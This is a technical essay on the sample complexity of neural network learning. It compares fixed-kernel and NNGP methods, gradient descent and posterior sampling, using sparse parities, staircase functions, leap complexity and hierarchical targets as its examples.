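Let $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_N$ be possible target functions. Measure the product of two functions by its average over the input distribution, $\langle f,g\rangle = \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)g(x)]$, and suppose the targets are orthonormal, so that $\langle\varphi_i,\varphi_j\rangle$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The learner must choose its predictor from a $p$-dimensional space $W$ that doesn't depend on which $\varphi_i$ is the true target. Let $u_1,\dots,u_p$ be an orthonormal basis of $W$. The best approximation to $\varphi_i$ in $W$ is its projection, which leaves a squared error of

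$$1-\sum_{k=1}^{p}\langle u_k,\varphi_i\rangle^2 .$$

For each $k$, the sum of $\langle u_k,\varphi_i\rangle^2$ over all the targets is at most $\|u_k\|^2 = 1$, because the targets are orthonormal. Each basis function therefore has a total of one unit to share among all $N$ targets. Averaging the error over the targets gives

$$\text{average squared error} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{p}{N} .$$

Kernel regression on $n$ training inputs returns a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $k(\cdot,x_i)$, which don't depend on the labels, so $p\le n$. Kernel regression needs at least $(1-\epsilon)N$ examples to reach an average squared error of $\epsilon$. This bound applies to the mean prediction of the NNGP posterior and of NTK training. Individual random draws vary around that mean, which can only increase the expected squared error.

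Sparse parities give a large set of orthogonal targets. If we write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, the parity of a set of bits is their product. The product of two different parities is another parity, which averages to zero over uniformly random inputs. With 50 bits, there are $\binom{50}{3}=19{,}600$ parities of 3 bits and $\binom{50}{5}=2{,}118{,}760$ parities of 5.

| | 3 bits among 50 | 5 bits among 50 |
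|---|---|---|
| Possible targets, $N$ | 19,600 | 2,118,760 |
| Minimum average squared error with 1,000 examples | 0.949 | 0.9995 |
| Minimum examples for an average squared error of 0.1 | 17,640 | 1,906,884 |

A predictor that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1, so a kernel with 1,000 examples does hardly better than that. The bound is an average over parities, so a kernel designed for one parity could still learn it easily. But the kernel of a fully connected network with identically distributed weights treats all input bits alike. With uniformly random inputs, its expected error is the same for every parity of a given size, so the bound applies to each one.

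These bounds hold even though the data contain enough information to identify the parity. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong parities, so a learner that could check all 19,600 sets of 3 bits would usually find the right one from 25 examples. Hsu also points out that the bound still holds if the learner chooses its training inputs in advance. With that freedom, other efficient algorithms can learn sparse parities from a number of examples that grows only with $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of input bits.

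The lower bound assumes that $W$ doesn't depend on the target. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, use a formula in which the final loss of any network trained with very small steps equals its initial loss plus a weighted sum of kernel values. The kernel value for two examples is the similarity of their loss gradients, added up along the whole training path. The labels affect the path and therefore the kernel, so the lower bound doesn't apply. A trained network can therefore have the form of a kernel method without the limitations of a fixed kernel.

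### What trained networks achieve on sparse parities

Researchers have published results that separate trained networks from fixed features since 2019. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, lists Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) and Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) among the early comparisons with kernels. Barzilai also lists Malach and colleagues (2021) for sparse parities and staircase functions (sums of terms that build on one another), and Damian and colleagues (2022) for targets with a few hidden directions. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), also by Allen-Zhu and Li, describes hierarchical targets that deep networks learn with polynomially many examples and in polynomial time, and proves a lower bound on the number of examples that kernel methods need for the same targets.

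Training may not find a function even when the network can represent it. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a two-layer network whose width is linear in the number of bits can represent any parity, while no kernel class of polynomial size can approximate all parities even weakly. But Barzilai writes that researchers strongly believe standard gradient training can't efficiently learn parities in general, when the number of relevant bits may grow with the input. The positive results on learning parities concern a small, fixed number $k$ of relevant bits among $d$.

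For that case, *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) proves that gradient descent succeeds with a width of $k\,2^{O(k)}\log k$, which doesn't depend on $d$, while fixed features need a dimension of $d^{\Omega(k)}$. But the proof requires $O(d^k)$ examples. Since $\binom dk$ is about $d^k/k!$, that is no fewer than the kernel bound, so the result shows a saving in hidden units but not in data.

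A later result does reduce the data needed. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), Kou and colleagues (2024) proved that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry learns the parity in about $\log d$ steps, with batches of about $d^{k-1}$ examples. This matches a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through averages of limited precision. Kernels need roughly $d/k!$ times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 3 bits among 50, $d^{k-1}$ is 2,500, well below the 19,600 possible parities. For 5 bits among 50, it is 6,250,000, which is more than the number of parities. The proven advantage is therefore asymptotic, and the formula doesn't establish one for 5 bits among 50. The 2025 paper also cites a conjecture that the best achievable rate is about $d^{k/2}$ for $k\ge2$, which would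 give about 350 and 18,000 examples for these two cases, again ignoring constants.

The number of possible parities also limits trained networks. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) derives lower bounds on a network's effective width, which counts only hidden units that compute noticeably different functions. For parities of $k$ out of $d$ input bits, the bound on the initial effective width depends on $\binom dk$, the number of such parities, although a learner can trade width against precision and training time.

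### Targets that depend on one hidden direction

The advantage in data is clearer for single-index models, where the inputs $z$ are $d$-dimensional Gaussian vectors and the label depends only on $\langle\theta^*,z\rangle$, the component of $z$ along an unknown direction $\theta^*$. Fixed features must cover every possible direction in advance. If the label is a polynomial of degree $q$ in this component, the degree-$q$ parts of the possible targets span a space of $\binom{d+q-1}{q}$ dimensions, or 171,700 for $d=100$ and $q=3$. So fixed features need on the order of $d^q$ dimensions to fit the targets well for all directions. A network that can turn its hidden weights towards $\theta^*$ needs only a few units aligned with it.

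At first, the gradient gives the network very little information about the right direction, $\theta^*$. Chen, Wu and colleagues explain why in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026). Let $s$ be the lowest nonzero degree in the target's expansion in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. For a hidden unit with weight vector $\theta$, the gradient's component towards $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle^{s-1}$. At a random start, the overlap between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $s=3$, the overlap is about 0.01 and the component about 0.0001. If SGD uses each example once, it needs about $d^{s-1}$ examples to average away the noise.

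Reusing examples can improve this a lot. A second gradient step on the same data contains higher powers of the label, which can reveal the direction through a lower-degree term. The relevant number is then the generative exponent $s^*$, the lowest degree that the label carries any information about. For the third Hermite polynomial, $s=3$ but $s^*=1$. For any polynomial, $s^*$ is at most 2. Earlier work showed that networks can learn polynomial targets from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do much better, since $d$ unknown numbers require on the order of $d$ examples.

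Some targets that aren't polynomials are harder to learn. For every value of $s^*$, Chen and colleagues give a gradient-based algorithm that trains a two-layer network with about $d^{s^*/2}$ examples, or about $d$ if that is larger. This matches the statistical query lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Their test case is $y=x^2e^{-x^2}$ with $x=\langle\theta^*,z\rangle$, for which $s^*=4$. The theory predicts about $d^2$ examples, and their experiments matched this, whereas plain minibatch SGD would need at least $d^3$. The algorithm perturbs the weights in a way designed for this problem, so the result shows what gradient methods can achieve but doesn't describe ordinary training.

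Two other results concern more standard training methods. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that layer-by-layer gradient descent learns a broad class of targets that depend on several hidden directions. It does so from about $d$ examples in about $d^2$ time, provided the hidden layer trains for more than a constant number of steps. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that for phase retrieval, a problem with a quadratic target, gradient descent on the full dataset can need fewer examples than the roughly $d\log d$ that one pass of SGD needs.

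### A separation that holds for every input distribution

All these results assume a particular input distribution, such as uniform bits or Gaussian vectors. Feldman and colleagues (2026) asked whether the computational advantage disappears if the network has to learn under every distribution, that is, whether the running time of a natural gradient-based method must then be at least roughly the number of fixed features that would be enough for the whole class of targets. Barzilai proved in October 2026 that the running time can be smaller.

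Each input has $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits, so $d=m^3$. The target has a hidden conjunction for each block, which specifies some bits that must be on and others that must be off. The label is $+1$ if at least one block satisfies its conjunction and $-1$ otherwise. With $m=2$, for example, the rule might be "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off in the first block, or bit 2 is on in the second block".

Barzilai measures how many fixed features a class of targets requires by its dimension complexity, the smallest $p$ for which some map from inputs to $p$ features lets every target in the class be written exactly as the sign of a weighted sum of the features. This measure depends only on signs, which avoids a limitation of the squared-error bound: a predictor with very uneven outputs could have a large squared error and still classify most inputs correctly. Building on Razborov and Sherstov (2010), Patel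 (2026) proved that the dimension complexity of this class is at least $2^{c_1m}$ for some constant $c_1>0$.

The network has two layers, with a separate group of ReLU units for each block. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Training has two stages.

In stage one, a single step moves each hidden-layer weight by one in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. While computing this gradient, the algorithm adds random noise to each unit's bias, separately for each example. As a result, a few units by chance switch on for only a small set $U$ of positive examples. A literal is a bit or its negation. In these units, the weight of every literal that is true in at least one example in $U$ rises by one, and the other weights don't change. Let $Z$ be the set of literals that are false in every example in $U$. Exactly $m^2$ literals in a block are true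 on any input, so such a unit's response to a new input depends almost entirely on how many literals in $Z$ are true.

If every example in $U$ satisfies the block's conjunction, then every literal that would violate the conjunction is false throughout $U$ and so belongs to $Z$. $Z$ may also contain irrelevant literals, but a small $U$ can remove most of these. For a cutoff $r$, if inputs that satisfy the conjunction often have more than $r$ true literals in $Z$, adding one of these inputs to $U$ removes more than $r$ literals from $Z$. A block has only $2m^2$ literals, so this can happen at most about $2m^2/r$ times. The argument works for any distribution because it uses only examples from the network's input distribution.

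Stage two freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights with ordinary SGD, a convex problem. The output layer has to distinguish inputs with no violating literals from those with 1 to $r$. A polynomial of degree about $\sqrt r\,\log(m/\varepsilon)$ can do this, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error rate, and combinations of the lucky units can approximate that polynomial.

The cutoff involves a trade-off. Lucky units are rare, and having enough of them requires a width whose logarithm is about $m^2/r$. The polynomial requires a width whose logarithm is about $\sqrt r$. These are equal at $r=m^{4/3}$, where both are $m^{2/3}$. With the logarithmic factors included, the total training cost is

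$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\big), \qquad\text{against a dimension of at least } 2^{\Omega(m)} \text{ for fixed features.}$$

As $m$ grows, the bound on the dimension eventually exceeds any fixed power of the bound on the training computation. But if all the hidden constants were one and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the dimension bound would overtake the training bound only when $m$ passed roughly 300 million. The trained network is also enormous, and its architecture already reflects the division into blocks. The comparison is slightly uneven because dimension complexity requires the features to represent every target exactly, while the network may make errors at rate $\varepsilon$. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without the injected noise can achieve the same result.

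### Fixed features and the posterior of a finite network

The bounds on squared error separate training from random sampling only at infinite width, where the NNGP posterior has fixed features. Samples from a finite network's posterior may also have task-specific features, and no theorem here calculates how much prior mass networks with such features have.

The comparison could even favour sampling. The statistical query bounds limit efficient algorithms, whereas the posterior is defined regardless of how much computation sampling from it takes. If the correct parity has enough prior mass in a small network, Guess and Check might identify it from a few dozen examples, while gradient descent would need thousands of examples, but Guess and Check would need an enormous number of draws.

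### Do missing features matter for generalization?

A dispute on the forum LessWrong centred on the same distinction. The post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argued that a network in the kernel limit could have something like a car detector only if it was already present at random initialization, which is very unlikely. The post therefore questioned whether the agreement Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and the NNGP would extend to complex tasks.

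One commenter objected that the kernel models had performed about as well as real networks. If these models also couldn't transfer what they learned to new tasks, transfer learning and good performance on the original task would need completely different explanations, which the commenter found implausible. The commenter also suggested that useful features might be combinations of many units, which can change even if no single unit does. The author conceded that some combinations change, and that the NTK can transfer a little by starting the second task from a different function. But this helps only if the two tasks relate to the output in the same way. The author also cited a study in which the NTKs of finite networks were less accurate than SGD by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on the small photographs of CIFAR and 18% on a subset of the larger ImageNet collection. Widening the networks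 narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The commenter said this moved them moderately towards the author's view.

A separate reply, *NTK doesn't learn features*, argued that the NTK learns no features because its initial ones can already approximate any function. The author answered that this ability has little to do with feature learning. Under the parity bound, for example, a kernel that can fit every parity still needs at least 17,640 examples to learn a 3-bit one well.

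The most direct defence of the sampling theory came in a discussion around another post, *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*. A defender argued that learned features don't improve generalization and mainly allow a network to be small. A narrow network has to adapt its early layers to express the target, while a very wide one can combine random features. A critic asked why three procedures should generalize alike: widening the network and fitting only the last layer, redrawing all the weights of a narrow network until it fits, and training the narrow network with SGD. The defender called the claim a conjecture and wanted a rigorous comparison between SGD and random sampling in finite networks before accepting it.

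The lower bounds are evidence against the first of these procedures. For single-index polynomials of degree three or more, random features at any width need far more data than the best gradient methods, so feature learning reduces the data needed as well as the network's width. The bounds do not show whether redrawing a narrow network's weights would generalize as well as SGD, which is the comparison the defender asked for.

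Hidden features can change during training without becoming useful. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the hidden representations change, from the quality of the features. It measures quality as the test error of the network's NTK minus the test error of the trained network. Mingard and Louis, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop the sampling theory.

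On staircase functions and on targets with a few hidden directions, the trained networks began to outperform their NTKs by orders of magnitude at around 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples. To test the measures of strength, Göring and colleagues trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which leave nothing general to learn. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the change in the NTK during training did not distinguish the two cases. On staircase functions it initially did, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference while leaving the test error largely unchanged. A measure based on how few last-layer features the network relies on did not distinguish correct labels from shuffled ones on either task.

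## Functions that gradient descent learns one part at a time

Guess and Check has to get every part of a function right in a single draw. Gradient descent can sometimes find the parts one after another, because learning one part changes the gradient in a way that reveals the next. It can therefore reach some functions quickly even though their prior mass is tiny. For most of the functions below, the available bounds suggest that sampling would also return the same function from the same data if it had unlimited time, at least in networks of moderate width.

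### What the gradient picks up in a staircase function

Take inputs of $d$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target

$$f^*(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced staircase functions such as this one. Suppose a hidden unit contributes $a\,\phi(w\cdot x)$ to the network's output. While the output is still close to zero, gradient descent on the squared error pushes the weight $w_i$ in proportion to

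$$a\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)\,\phi'(w\cdot x)\,x_i\big], \qquad \phi'(w\cdot x) \approx \phi'(0) + \phi''(0)\,(w\cdot x) + \tfrac12\phi'''(0)\,(w\cdot x)^2 .$$

A product of distinct bits averages to zero, so most terms vanish. If $a$ and all the derivatives equal 1, the largest remaining term for each weight is as follows.

| Weight | Push under the staircase | Push under $x_1x_2x_3$ alone |
|---|---|---|
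| $w_1$ | $1$ | $w_2w_3$ |
| $w_2$ | $w_1$ | $w_1w_3$ |
| $w_3$ | $w_1w_2$ | $w_1w_2$ |
| $w_j$, an irrelevant bit | $w_1w_j$ | $w_1w_2w_3w_j$ |

The staircase has a correlation of 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with every other single bit, so at the start only $w_1$ has a large gradient. Once $w_1$ has grown, the unit's slope $\phi'$ depends on $x_1$. The gradient for $w_2$ then includes the target's correlation with $x_1x_2$, and $w_2$ starts to move. When $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both large, $w_3$ starts to move in the same way. If all the weights start at zero, then early in training $w_1$ grows like $t$, $w_2$ like $t^2/2$ and $w_3$ like $t^4/8$, while the irrelevant weights stay at zero.

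When the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, weights that start at zero never move. From a random start, the initial gradient signal is only about $1/d$, as weak as for a single-index target whose lowest Hermite degree is 3. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) points out that a parity of uniformly random bits is uncorrelated with the product of any smaller subset of those bits, so gradient descent has no easier product to learn first.

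### A guessing game

A guessing game roughly illustrates how much learning one part at a time shortens the search. A player has to name three different secret coordinates, in order, from a list of 50. If the player learns only whether the whole answer is right, there are $50\times49\times48 = 117{,}600$ possible answers to try. If the player can check each coordinate separately, $50+49+48 = 147$ checks are always enough. For ten coordinates, the numbers are about $3.7\times10^{16}$ and 455.

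The game illustrates how long a search takes, but it doesn't prove anything about networks, because gradient descent changes all the weights at once and works with noisy averages. It still separates the two claims, since both versions end with the same three coordinates and checking them one by one only shortens the search.

### The merged-staircase property

Every function of $\pm1$ bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. Let $S_1,\dots,S_m$ be the sets of bits in the products with nonzero weight. The function has the merged-staircase property if some ordering of these sets satisfies

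$$\big|S_i \setminus (S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\big| \le 1 \quad\text{for every } i,$$

so that each product brings in at most one new bit. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has the property, while $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ doesn't, because $x_3x_4$ brings in two new bits.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, asked which targets a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$. They assumed uniformly random bits, a fixed number $P$ of relevant bits, mean-field scaling and SGD that uses each example once. They proved that a target must have the merged-staircase property to be learned in this setting. As $d$ grows, the initial weights on the relevant bits shrink to zero, and some may stay there during training. With $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, for instance, $w_1$ grows, but every term in the gradient for $w_2$ or $w_3$ has $w_2$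 or $w_3$ as a factor, so both stay at zero.

The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of the nonzero coefficients. One exception is $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$. Swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves this target unchanged, so training keeps $w_1=w_2$ and $w_3=w_4$. The network must then give $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ the same coefficient, although their coefficients in the target are 1 and 0.

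The general proof applies to networks whose hidden layer is trained before the output layer. It uses a polynomial activation of degree $2^{8P}$ for $P$ relevant bits, which is about 17 million for three bits. For plain staircases, Abbe and colleagues needed only a smooth activation with nonzero derivatives at zero. In their simulation with 100 input bits, 100 hidden units and a four-step staircase, SGD learned the four products in order of degree.

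### Leap complexity

Many targets bring in several bits at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the leap, the largest number of new bits that any product adds under the best possible ordering:

$$\text{Leap}(f) = \min_{\text{orderings}}\ \max_i\ \big|S_i \setminus (S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\big| .$$

Staircases have leap 1, $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 2, and $x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 3. For Gaussian inputs, the products are made of Hermite polynomials, and a new variable counts as many times as its degree. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that even a sum of two ReLU units has leap 2. The direction halfway between the units' weight vectors gives a signal at a random start, while the direction that separates them gives a smaller, quadratic signal, so the network learns it later.

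The 2023 paper conjectures that SGD needs about $d^{\max(\text{Leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, each on a new example. The conjecture covers fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric initialization, and target functions with a fixed number of relevant variables and almost any coefficients. For $d = 50$ input bits, dropping constants and logarithmic factors gives the following numbers of examples, next to the numbers that kernels require.

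| Target | Leap | Kernel methods | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 6 | $d^6 \approx 1.6\times10^{10}$ | $d^5 \approx 3.1\times10^{8}$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 3 | $d^6 \approx 1.6\times10^{10}$ | $d^2 = 2{,}500$ |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 1 | $d^6 \approx 1.6\times10^{10}$ | $d = 50$ |

Adding one intermediate product cuts the SGD figure by a factor of 125,000, while the kernel figure depends only on the highest degree.

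Abbe and colleagues proved a restricted version for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, covering nested products that each add a leap of at least two. They trained the layers separately and projected the hidden weights to keep them from growing too large. In an experiment without these modifications, they used 100 input bits, 300 hidden units and the target $x_1 + x_1\cdots x_5 + x_1\cdots x_9 + x_1\cdots x_{14}$. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. SGD learned the four terms after roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, as predicted for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. They conjecture that reusing examples could reduce the data needed to about $d^{\max(\text{Leap}/2,\,1)}$.

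Greedy regression trees, which choose one variable to split on at a time, also benefit from this structure. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) compares them with networks trained with SGD. If the leap conjecture is true, the networks do better than the trees on functions without the merged-staircase property but worse on functions with it.

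### Would random sampling find the same functions?

None of these theorems gives a posterior. Abbe and colleagues note that the four-bit staircase and the product of four bits have similar statistical complexity but different computational complexity. A learner with unlimited time should therefore need a similar amount of data for both, but the amount a posterior sampler needs depends on the target's prior mass.

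Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a bound that makes this precise for targets with two possible labels. Let $p$ be the prior mass of the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Guess and Check returns a function with an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{-\ln p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon} .$$

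Guess and Check would draw the target after about $1/p$ attempts, so it tries at most about that many candidates. To pass, a bad candidate must label every training example correctly by luck, and the number of examples needed to rule out all the bad candidates grows only with the logarithm of how many there are.

To bound $p$ from below, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each weight independently takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability. A wide network computes the target if a few of its hidden units copy a small network that computes the target and the other units have output weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything.

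Small networks exist for both three-bit targets. Write $r$ for the ReLU activation. With $s=x_1+x_2+x_3$,

$$x_1x_2x_3 = -1 + r(s+3) - 2\,r(s+1) + 2\,r(s-1) .$$

The bound applies only to functions with two labels, so we use only the sign of the staircase, which still has leap 1. With $u = 3x_1-x_2+x_3$, the sign of the staircase is the sign of $-1 + r(u+3) - 4\,r(u-3)$. All these weights are integers from $-4$ to $3$, so $Q=8$ is enough. For a network with 50 inputs and 100 hidden units, this gives the following bounds.

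| | Sign of the staircase | $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 1 | 3 |
| Weights that need a specific value | 203 | 254 |
| Prior mass, at least | about $10^{-183}$ | about $10^{-229}$ |
| Examples that are enough for 90% accuracy, with 90% confidence | 4,300 | 5,400 |

The amount of data the sampler needs hardly depends on whether the target has a staircase. At a fixed network width, its bounds for the staircase and the product both grow in proportion to $d$. SGD is conjectured to need an amount of data that also grows like $d$ for the staircase, but like $d^2$ for the product. So the sampler would find the staircase from about as much data as SGD, up to constants, and for large $d$ it would find the product from less. Neither target is therefore an example of a function that SGD finds and the sampler would miss.

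Gradient descent and random sampling differ in how they search for these functions. Under the prior-mass bounds, Guess and Check could need up to $10^{183}$ draws for the staircase and $10^{229}$ for the product. Better sampling methods exist, but *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (2024) describes their lack of polynomial-time guarantees as a barrier to using them on neural networks.

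The calculation relies on weights that can be exactly zero, and its bound weakens as the network widens because every additional unused unit needs an output weight of zero. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for very wide networks. At infinite width, the NNGP posterior needs on the order of $d^3$ examples for either target. A feature-learning network trained on a staircase does reach a function that sampling from that posterior would miss.

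*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports experiments with finite networks trained on sparse parities using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient training that approximates posterior sampling if it runs for long enough. The test error dropped sharply once there were enough examples. This suggests that the posterior of a finite network can favour the right parity, although the method uses gradients to find it.

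### Hierarchies with many levels

Staircases add one bit at a time, but a hierarchy can also combine large parts that the network has already learned. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study targets in which the degree doubles at each level. With eight bits, one such target is a weighted sum of

$$x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8, \qquad x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8, \qquad x_1x_2\cdots x_8 .$$

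The learner isn't given the pairs of parts that combine at each level. Each layer of the network forms products of at most two features, taken from the inputs and the previous layer's output. Training adjusts one weight at a time and removes the products whose weights stay near zero. With 64 bits, each layer tests only 8,129 of the roughly $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible products.

Ren and colleagues proved that the network size, training time and number of examples are all polynomial in $d$, but the powers are high. With constants set to one, the bound for 64 bits is more than $10^{21}$ examples, which exceeds the number of possible inputs, though at 128 bits it no longer does. The architecture is also specific to this kind of target.

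They also proved that constant-depth networks with smooth activations and suitably bounded weights can't even approximate these targets when $d$ is large. This separates deep networks from shallow ones, but not gradient descent from sampling, because neither method can find a function that the network can't express.

For the deep network, the number of examples a sampler would need depends on a prior mass that nobody has calculated. There are about $10^{70}$ ways to choose the pairs for 64 bits. If a sampler drew only from these functions, each equally likely, a standard counting bound shows that about 1,640 examples would be enough to match the target on 90% of inputs, with 90% confidence. A real network's prior also includes a huge number of other functions, so the sampler could need many more examples.

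Other recent work on compositional targets also lacks a comparison to the posterior. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) notes that information-theoretic bounds for such targets do not describe what gradient descent can learn from a finite training set. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) cites a result by Cagnetta and Wyart that a model predicting the last token of a sequence learns the hidden structure level by level, from a number of examples polynomial in the sequence length. Learning by levels doesn't require gradient training. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) instead uses a sequence of spectral estimators, one for each layer.

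*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) gives the clearest answer about sampling. It studies examples that each have many labels, which form a hierarchy the learner doesn't know. The simplest labels are signs of low-degree polynomials in the input, and each later label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in simpler labels. For images, the levels might run from curved lines to wheels to cars.

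Daniely trains a residual network one block at a time. Each block adds a correction to the previous block's output, and training it means fitting a linear function of random features, which is a convex problem. The first block learns the simplest labels. Later blocks push the predictions of those labels closer to $+1$ or $-1$, until the next level of labels becomes a simple function of the network's output. For polynomials of fixed degree, the training time, network size and number of examples are polynomial in the other parameters. The hierarchy can be deep enough to include any polynomial-size circuit.

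This requires much more help than a staircase, where the target's own simple terms reveal the next step. Here, every training example has to come with all of its labels, including the intermediate ones. With only the final label, some targets, such as cryptographic functions, would probably be intractable to learn. The proof also uses a nonstandard loss and doesn't cover the usual practice of training all the layers together.

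The error bound, however, doesn't depend on gradient descent. Daniely derives it by counting the trained parameters, and the underlying lemma applies to any algorithm that fits all the training labels with a sufficient margin, using the same network and the same bounded range of weights. Guess and Check would therefore have the same error bound, given the same data, if it drew weights from that range and accepted only fits with that margin. It might return a different function, but that function would also agree with the target on most inputs. Only the gradient method is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

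## Functions that sampling would favour and gradient descent rarely finds

Gradient descent can also miss a function that has almost all of the posterior probability. The clearest examples are parities that may involve any number of the input bits, not just a few as in sparse parities.

### A parity over any subset of 50 bits

Suppose a model takes 50 input bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and has 50 weights, each 0 or 1. The weights select a subset of the bits, and the model outputs the product of the bits in that subset, called their parity. Each of the $2^{50}$ weight settings (about $1.1\times10^{15}$) computes a different parity function. If all settings are equally likely, every parity function has prior probability $2^{-50}$.

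Suppose one of these parities labels 60 random inputs. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each wrong parity matches all 60 labels with probability $2^{-60}$. The probability that at least one wrong parity matches them all is therefore below $2^{50}\times2^{-60}$, or about 0.001. If none does, the right parity has all the posterior probability, and Guess and Check always returns it, after about $10^{15}$ draws on average.

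Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the same parity almost at once. Each label shows whether the number of $-1$ bits in the subset is odd or even, which gives one linear equation in the weights, modulo 2. Solving 60 of these equations for 50 unknowns takes roughly 150,000 bit operations.

Gradient descent needs weights that vary continuously. One option is to let each weight take any value from 0 to 1 and to define the output as

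$$p_w(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{50}\,(1 - w_i + w_i x_i),$$

which equals the parity whenever all the weights are 0 or 1. If every weight starts at one half, each bit equal to $-1$ contributes a factor of zero. The gradient is then exactly zero on any input with two or more such bits. That almost certainly includes all 60 training inputs, so training never moves.

### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

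This starting point is unusually bad, but a better start or a better architecture doesn't remove the problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a limit that applies to every differentiable model $p_w$. Let the target $h$ be one of $N$ orthogonal functions, each with an average square of at most 1. For the expected squared loss $F_h(w) = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(p_w(x)-h(x))^2]$, the gradient is

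$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}[p_w\nabla p_w] - \mathbb{E}[h\,\nabla p_w] .$$

Only the second term depends on the target. For each weight $w_j$, it is the correlation of $h$ with the function $\partial p_w/\partial w_j$, which is the same for every target. Because the targets are orthogonal, the squares of these correlations add up to at most $\mathbb{E}[(\partial p_w/\partial w_j)^2]$ over all $N$ targets. The lower bound for fixed features rests on the same kind of budget. Adding up over the weights and dividing by $N$ gives

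$$\frac1N\sum_h \big\|\nabla F_h(w) - \bar g(w)\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{G(w)^2}{N}, \qquad G(w)^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\nabla p_w\|^2,$$

where $\bar g(w)$ is the average gradient over all the targets. For parities of 50 bits, $1/N$ is about $10^{-15}$. This bounds the squared difference, so the gradient itself typically differs between targets by at most about $3\times10^{-8}$ times $G$. In the product model with all weights at one half, the bound holds with equality.

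An optimizer has to estimate the expected gradient from examples. With $B$ examples the sampling error is roughly $G/\sqrt B$, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target can be distinguished from this error only when $B$ is around $N$, or $10^{15}$ examples. Scaling up the gradient doesn't help, because it scales up the sampling error too.

The effect persists over many steps. Suppose each gradient may be off by up to $10^{-5}G$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most about one parity in 100,000 has a gradient further than that from the average at any one weight setting. A path of 1,000 steps is therefore consistent with about 99% of all parities, so it gives almost no information about which one is correct.

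Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer with ten ReLU units per input bit, which is enough to express any parity. Accuracy fell as they added input bits, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

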